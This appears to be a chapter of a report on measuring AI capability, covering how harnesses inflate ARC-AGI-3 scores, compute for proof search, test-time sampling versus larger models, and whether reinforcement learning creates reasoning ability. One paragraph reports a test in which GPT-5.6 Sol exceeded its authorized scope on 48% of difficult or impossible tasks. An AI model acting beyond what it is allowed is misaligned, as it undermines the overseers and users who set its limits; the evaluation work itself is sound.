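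OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published at the model's launch, said the model had saturated the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. Many reports compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like comparison on the standard harness as 62.7% against 7.8%, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. The newer model gained 55 points with the harness held fixed, and changing the harness added another 37.

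### Harnesses that turn a game into a program

Zeng and colleagues went further than preserving memory and built Schema, a harness in which the model writes the game's rules as a program. The model checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, corrects the program when it is wrong, and plans its moves by running it. The scores below are for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same public games.

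| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

The last score is self-reported. Zeng and colleagues first ran every game at one effort level, then reran any game that scored below 80 at the maximum level and kept the higher of its two scores. This rule raises scores even if the harness has no effect. For example, if each run of a game scores 100 half the time and 60 otherwise, a single run averages 80, but the rule produces an average of 90.

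The second chance cannot explain the whole difference. Keeping the higher of two scores can at most double the average, so two runs that each averaged 38.3% would give no more than 76.6%. The rest must come from the harness or from additional computation. The games were also public, so the developers could have adjusted Schema to suit them, even unintentionally.

Another company's model showed similar gains. Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands Agents harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard, and TNW reports that Opus 5 also completed every level with a harness from Nvidia. These reports show that the model can do far better with help than its standard score, but not how much of the improvement came from memory, tools or extra calls.

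ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

A more elaborate harness is not always better. ARC Prize described three open systems that won prizes in June 2026. The first, The Duck by Tufa Labs, used a model with 27 billion weights that played by writing Python. Its developers found that their hand-designed tools made the model worse. The third system could generate several candidate moves and have an arbiter choose among them, but both features were switched off in its best run. These are observations from a competition, not controlled tests.

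The Duck also deletes its oldest messages, as OpenAI says the official harness did. But it came first, perhaps because it keeps the game state in Python variables, outside the conversation. Frieder's later system saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. The common feature is that the model can recover what it has learned, whether from its earlier reasoning, a summary, a program or a file.

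### Scores at the end of 2026

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that ARC Prize confirmed the first perfect score in November. The table combines the earlier GPT-6 Astra results with the figures Faisal gives from ARC Prize's December review.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
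| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

With adapters, the three tested models are within 2.5 points of one another, too close for the benchmark to rank them. With the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points and Gemini 4 Argon by 31. That ranking might be very useful to someone who wants to know how well a model keeps its own notes, but it would be of little use to a developer choosing a model for a product with good memory.

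Much smaller systems now reach similar scores with specialized harnesses. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.6%, and Frieder's system scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard after nine hours on one GPU. Both scores are slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's with the standard harness. These results do not show that the smaller models are equally capable, because the scores may come from different sets of games and one of Frieder's entries used a model with extra training.

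### Systems that found mathematical proofs in 2026

Reports of research results give even less detail about the procedure than leaderboards do. In 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, and OpenAI produced a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Faisal's account mentions both results but omits the number of calls, the cost, the number of failed attempts and how Alpöge and Claude divided the work.

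The computation a proof takes depends on both the running time and the number of calls running in parallel. At 50 tokens per second, one session would generate about 8.6 million tokens in two days, and a thousand sessions about 8.6 billion. Without the number of sessions, nobody can compare a run with independent sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

A proof checker such as Lean can make very long runs worthwhile because a sound checker accepts no wrong proofs. If only one attempt in a million is correct, a judge that accepts one wrong proof in 10,000 will accept about a hundred wrong proofs for each correct one.

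The checker also helps during the search. A system can divide a proof into smaller statements, called lemmas, and keep each one that passes. Later attempts can safely build on these lemmas, whereas the learned scorers used in tree search sometimes accept wrong steps. The checker does not supply the idea for a proof or identify useful lemmas. People must also confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, because Lean checks only the formal version.

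A proof that passes these checks settles the mathematical question, however many attempts it took. Judging the system's reliability also requires a record of its failures, because a system that solves one famous problem after failing on 500 others is much less reliable than one that solves half the problems it tries.

### Measuring what a model can do

A low benchmark score shows what a model achieved with one harness and budget, but does not show that the model lacks the ability. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, when it was scoring 7.8% on simple games. Later harnesses showed that the model could learn unfamiliar rules despite that score.

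This matters most for dangerous abilities, because a test may influence whether a company releases a model and with what safeguards. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI raised the published score of the older GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, from 5.5% to 11.5%. TNW reports that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. The lower figure is the better guide to what a customer could do with the product at that time, while the higher one is more relevant to what the model could do inside the company or for someone who stole its weights.

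Results also depend on the number of attempts. If a model can break into a system 1% of the time, a test with one attempt will usually record a failure, but at least one of 300 independent attempts would succeed 95% of the time. Hackers can often tell when an attack has worked, so coverage may be the right measure of danger. Coverage is less suitable if a failed attempt alerts the defenders and prevents further attempts.

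Rare misbehavior also matters when a model is used many times. In a test of whether models exceed their authorized scope on difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is a large improvement, but a measured rate of 0% does not rule out rare failures. A run of 1,000 trials without a failure would be consistent with a true rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar tasks.

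GPT-6 Astra's better harness was also the cheaper one, so evaluators cannot rely on a spending limit to bound what a model can do. An outsider with less money but a better harness could get more from the model than the original test did. A useful evaluation needs several harnesses, including one with good memory and tools, each tested with a range of token budgets and numbers of attempts. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluation has not found the model's limit.

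Even ordinary rankings can depend on the budget. On an index of general ability from the firm Artificial Analysis, TecStudio gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 at $26.50 per task and GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 62 at $4 per task. Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that the two tie at 62 when Fable 5.2 runs one effort level lower.

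## Sampling compared with larger models and further training

Instead of sampling more, a developer can use a larger model or train the existing one further. Training is a one-time cost, while repeated sampling adds a cost to every question, so the cheaper option depends on how much people use the model and how hard their questions are.

### Matching the method to the difficulty

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how far sampling can replace model size. They used Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 competition problems from MATH and sorted them into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 samples. They also trained a verifier to estimate, after each step of a solution, the chance that it would turn out right.

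Beam search guided by this verifier beat best-of-N with a score-weighted vote at small budgets, but fell behind as the budget grew to 256 samples. On the two easiest levels, its accuracy dropped with more search, probably because it found solutions that the verifier overrated, such as those that were repetitive or only one or two steps long. Beam search was consistently better than best-of-N on levels 3 and 4. No method made much progress on the hardest level.

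For revision, Snell and colleagues trained the model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. The trained model still turned about 38% of right answers into wrong ones, so they used a verifier or a vote to choose among all the answers in the chain. With this selection, revising in sequence beat drawing the same number of independent samples, which most self-correction without such training failed to do in the equal-compute tests. Revision alone worked best on easy problems, while several independent chains worked better on harder ones.

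Choosing the best method for each difficulty level saved up to three-quarters of the computation. For example, 64 samples divided in this way between revisions and independent chains could outperform best-of-N with 256. However, Snell and colleagues did not count the computation needed to estimate difficulty. They used 2,048 samples for this, 32 times the 64-sample budget, so the method saves computation only if difficulty can be estimated with much less.

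### A small model against one 14 times larger

Snell and colleagues then compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many weights and the same amount of training data. Suppose training the small model takes X operations and answering all its users' questions once takes Y. A model M times larger needs M(X + Y). To use the same total, the small model can multiply its inference by c, where

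X + cY = M(X + Y), so c = M + (M − 1)X/Y.

Training takes about six operations per weight and token, and inference about four when it includes a verifier. If R is the number of tokens the model generates over its lifetime divided by the number it was trained on, then X/Y = 1.5/R and

c = M + 1.5(M − 1)/R.

The table gives c for the three values of R in the experiment. The other columns show coverage with c samples for problems that the small model solves 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the time.

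| R | Samples per question, c | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (light use) | 258 | over 99% | 93% | 23% |
| 0.40 | 63 | over 99% | 47% | 6% |
| 11 (heavy use) | 16 | 81% | 15% | 2% |

If the large model solves half the problems in each group with a single answer, sampling with a perfect selector beats it at every level of use on the 10% problems, only with light use on the 1% problems, and never on the 0.1% problems.

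In the experiment, too, the small model did better on easy and intermediate problems or with light use, and the large model did better on hard problems or with heavy use. In relative terms, the small model's accuracy ranged from 27.8% above the large model's to 37.2% below it with revisions, and from 19.1% above to 52.9% below with search.

The comparison favors the small model in one respect, because the large model gave only one greedy answer per problem. A developer could also take a vote over a few samples from the large model. For someone choosing between two existing models, the compute used for training no longer matters. The small model then gets only about 14 times as much inference, which is close to the heavy-use case.

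Snell and colleagues note that two other groups have reproduced their main findings with open models. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) goes further by choosing model size, training data and number of samples together. When the compute budget includes repeated sampling, the best model is much smaller and trained on more data than under the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per weight. Sampling from a small model takes less compute, and longer training makes each sample better. The result held on eight tasks, but the paper does not test larger scales.

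More samples are not always a good substitute for more training. Krajewski and colleagues found that, on programming tasks, coverage rises faster with the number of samples in better-trained models. As the better model draws more samples, a less-trained model therefore needs a growing multiple of that number to match it.

### Base models and reinforcement learning

Reasoning models usually start from a *base model*, which has learned only to continue text. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in the comparison with GEPA, draws several answers to each problem and makes those that score above their average more likely. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve new problems or makes it produce solutions it could already find.

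*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one sample, but with tens or hundreds of samples the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 samples.

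The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B changed during GRPO training. The results are for 821 Omni-MATH competition problems that the researchers kept out of training.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 sample | Omni-MATH, 256 samples | MATH-500, 1 sample | MATH-500, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
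| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training can raise accuracy with one sample and lower coverage with many samples if it helps on some problems and hurts on others. Suppose it raises the success rate on one problem from 5% to 60% and lowers it on another from 1% to zero. Average accuracy with one sample rises from 3% to 30%, but average coverage with 256 samples falls from 96% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues conclude that training mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 that the base model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems. On a sample of programming problems, however, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed.

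The paper's results are more mixed than its conclusion suggests. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all the trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH-500 at 256 samples, and three scored slightly higher on the Omni-MATH test problems. The clearest losses appear later in training.

### When the coverage curves really cross

Lucky guesses could favor base models, because their answers vary more. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, they found one for five of the base model's six problems and four of the trained model's six. The curves also crossed on programming tasks, where guessing rarely works. Guessing is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the AIME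 sample is too small to show how much guessing matters there.

The number of samples is another limitation. Singh and Singh showed that n samples per problem cannot by themselves settle what happens beyond n. Even up to n, neighboring points on a curve come from the same samples, so their errors tend to be correlated. To accept a crossover, *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) therefore requires simultaneous evidence across the whole curve that the trained model leads at one sample count and trails at a larger one.

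Yang tested nine public models on 1,000 problems, with limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. One model met the standard by a narrow margin, and none did after a correction for testing many models. The curves crossed visibly for all four of the models that came from Yue and colleagues' study, but three of those crossings could be due to chance. Still, a failed test is weak evidence against a crossing. For one of the nine models, for example, the test had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a loss of the estimated size.

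Token limits can also change whether the curves cross. On one set of problems, an 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of a base model's answers but only 12.2% of those from DeepScaleR, a model trained from it. At that limit, the two models' curves did not cross within 64 samples. With a 32,000-token limit, few answers were cut off, and there was statistical support for a crossing.

Yang then tested four pairs of models on 1,060 new competition problems, with 128 samples per problem and up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The last column is derived from the published differences.

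| Trained model | Lead over its starting model, 1 sample | Lead, 128 samples | Problems solved only before training | Problems solved only after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 | −2.1 | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason-7B | 5.3 | 0.8 | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 | −0.1 | 22 | 21 |

The evidence supports a crossing for the two smaller models but not for the two larger ones, so reinforcement learning does not always produce one. ProRL's result is important because its developers argue that long training on varied tasks extends what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar argument for curriculum training. ProRL lost coverage on these mathematics problems despite its long training, though it may have gained coverage in other subjects.

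The 11 to 22 problems that each model solved only after training are the best evidence in this test for new ability. But 128 samples can miss a rare success, so some of these problems may have been solvable before training. For the same reason, problems that seem lost after training may still be solvable. Yang drew 4,352 samples for each of 22 problems that ProRL seemed to have lost in a related test, and 9 were solved while 13 remained unsolved.

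Training made some hard problems easier and others harder. ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one 105 times and the other not at all. On problems they could no longer solve, trained models often repeated one wrong answer. In about half the cases, this was also the most common wrong answer before training. Even when Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

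In a controlled experiment, Yang trained four versions of the same small base model with GRPO and a fifth to imitate written solutions, then tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 samples each for the hardest. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 samples, and at the largest sample count they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than it did. The version trained on written solutions solved 24 more than the base model. The GRPO deficits at the largest sample count are within the margin of error, and the point where a GRPO version fell behind the base model met the full statistical standard in only one of the four cases. Training also lasted only about 100 updates.

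Written solutions contain information that a right-or-wrong reward does not. Consistent with this, Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 had higher coverage than its base model at every sample count. In on-policy distillation, the student instead writes its own solutions and a teacher model guides each token. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation Through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* that this method also raised single-sample accuracy but lowered coverage at large k in 22 of 32 mathematics comparisons. This reversal did not appear in any of the 16 comparisons on code or the 16 on factual questions. On one programming benchmark, the gain grew from 2.3 points with one sample to 18.8 with 512.

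Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how many of a model's tokens have to change to produce the gain from reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO raised its accuracy with one sample from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%.

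The base model can therefore write nearly all of a better solution, but it needs the trained model at a few decisions. With 256 samples, the two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. The combination runs both models at every token, so the comparison is not at equal compute.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

If training mainly makes likely solutions more likely, a sampling method might achieve the same effect without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by sampling complete texts in proportion to p^α, where p is the base model's probability of writing the text and α is usually 4.

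Lowering the temperature to 1/α applies the power α to each token's probability separately, regardless of what can follow that token. Suppose a solution can begin with "Factor", which has one continuation, or "Expand", which has two equally likely ones.

| Complete solution | Base model | Temperature of 1/4 | p⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 40% | 16.5% | 61.2% |
| Expand, first continuation | 30% | 41.8% | 19.4% |
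| Expand, second continuation | 30% | 41.8% | 19.4% |

At the lower temperature, the model first chooses between openings with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, so it picks "Factor" with probability 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴) = 16.5%. Sampling from p⁴ weights complete solutions instead, so the probability of picking "Factor" is 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴) = 61.2%.

This helps if "Factor" is right and both other solutions are wrong. But if both "Expand" solutions reach the same right answer, sampling from p⁴ lowers accuracy from 60% to 38.8%, because power sampling favors the most probable text. A vote over enough ordinary samples would return the most probable answer, which in this case is the right one.

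No program can list every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate p^α by repeated rewriting:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program compares the old and new versions and decides which to keep.
4. After ten rewrites, the model adds another block and the process repeats until the solution is complete.

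The new version replaces the old one with probability

min{1, [p(new)/p(old)]^α × q(old | new)/q(new | old)},

where q(new | old) is the chance of proposing the new version from the old one. The q terms correct for the fact that the model proposes some texts more often than others. In the example, suppose the base model rewrites the whole solution at a temperature of 1. The program always accepts a move from a 30% solution to the 40% one, but accepts the reverse move only (3/4)³ = 42% of the time.

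The GRPO models in the table had trained on mathematics problems from MATH.

| Model and benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
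| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics with the Qwen models and beat it on code. However, a lower temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math gained on MATH-500. The 60-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval with Phi is misleading because training on mathematics had made that model worse than it was before.

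Repeated rewriting generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as a single answer, where T is the solution's length in tokens, N is the number of rewrites per block and B is the number of tokens per block. With N = 10, T = 679 and B = 192, that is 8.84 times as many. The natural baseline is therefore a vote over about nine samples, which Karan and Du did not test. In *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026), power sampling and majority voting each did better on some datasets. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study by Talwar and colleagues in which best-of-N recovered most of power sampling's gains. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a parallel version that is 7 to 40 times faster and matched or outperformed the original in 13 of 16 tests, so waiting time is now less of an obstacle.

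Later tests found smaller gains. Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already favors likely tokens. Power sampling added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 20.0% with ordinary sampling, 16.7% with power sampling and 26.7% after reinforcement learning. All the methods had a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. Power sampling more often ended without a final answer, so a longer limit might help it.

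The effect on coverage is also uncertain. Karan and Du found that power sampling covered more problems than either the base model or GRPO until the base model caught up at large k. Zhang and colleagues found that eight power samples from Qwen3-4B-Base covered 400 of the 500 MATH problems, while eight ordinary samples covered 408. The strength of the sharpening may matter. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), α = 1.5 raised coverage but α = 4 lowered it. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the best α varies between questions within one dataset, and a user cannot know it in advance.

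Sharpening can also be done once, during training, instead of for every question. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on its own candidate answers, weighted by the sharpened distribution of a frozen teacher. A single answer from the trained model scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than published power sampling with 64 candidates.

### Creating ability or revealing it

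Drawing more independent samples from a fixed model does not change its chance of solving a problem on any one attempt. In that sense, repeated sampling only reveals ability the model already has. Whether training creates ability depends on how ability is defined.

Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on how ability is defined. If any chance of success above zero counts, almost nothing can create an ability, because, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Reinforcement learning clearly does create ability in the sense of being right on the first attempt, since it nearly tripled Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on new Omni-MATH problems. Coverage with a fixed number of samples lies between these definitions. Measured this way, training DeepScaleR made 12 more problems solvable and 33 no longer solvable, and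 these counts would change with the number of samples.

The definition matters most for problems with many steps. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will get the whole solution right about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will get the whole solution right about 35% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but before training, no realistic number of samples would have included a complete solution. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites a paper arguing that reinforcement learning teaches new skills in a similar way, by combining old ones.

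A harness can have the same effect without further training. If a reliable checker tests each step before the model continues, the model needs about ten samples per step, or 100 in total. The checker's outside information lets the model solve a problem that it would almost never solve alone.
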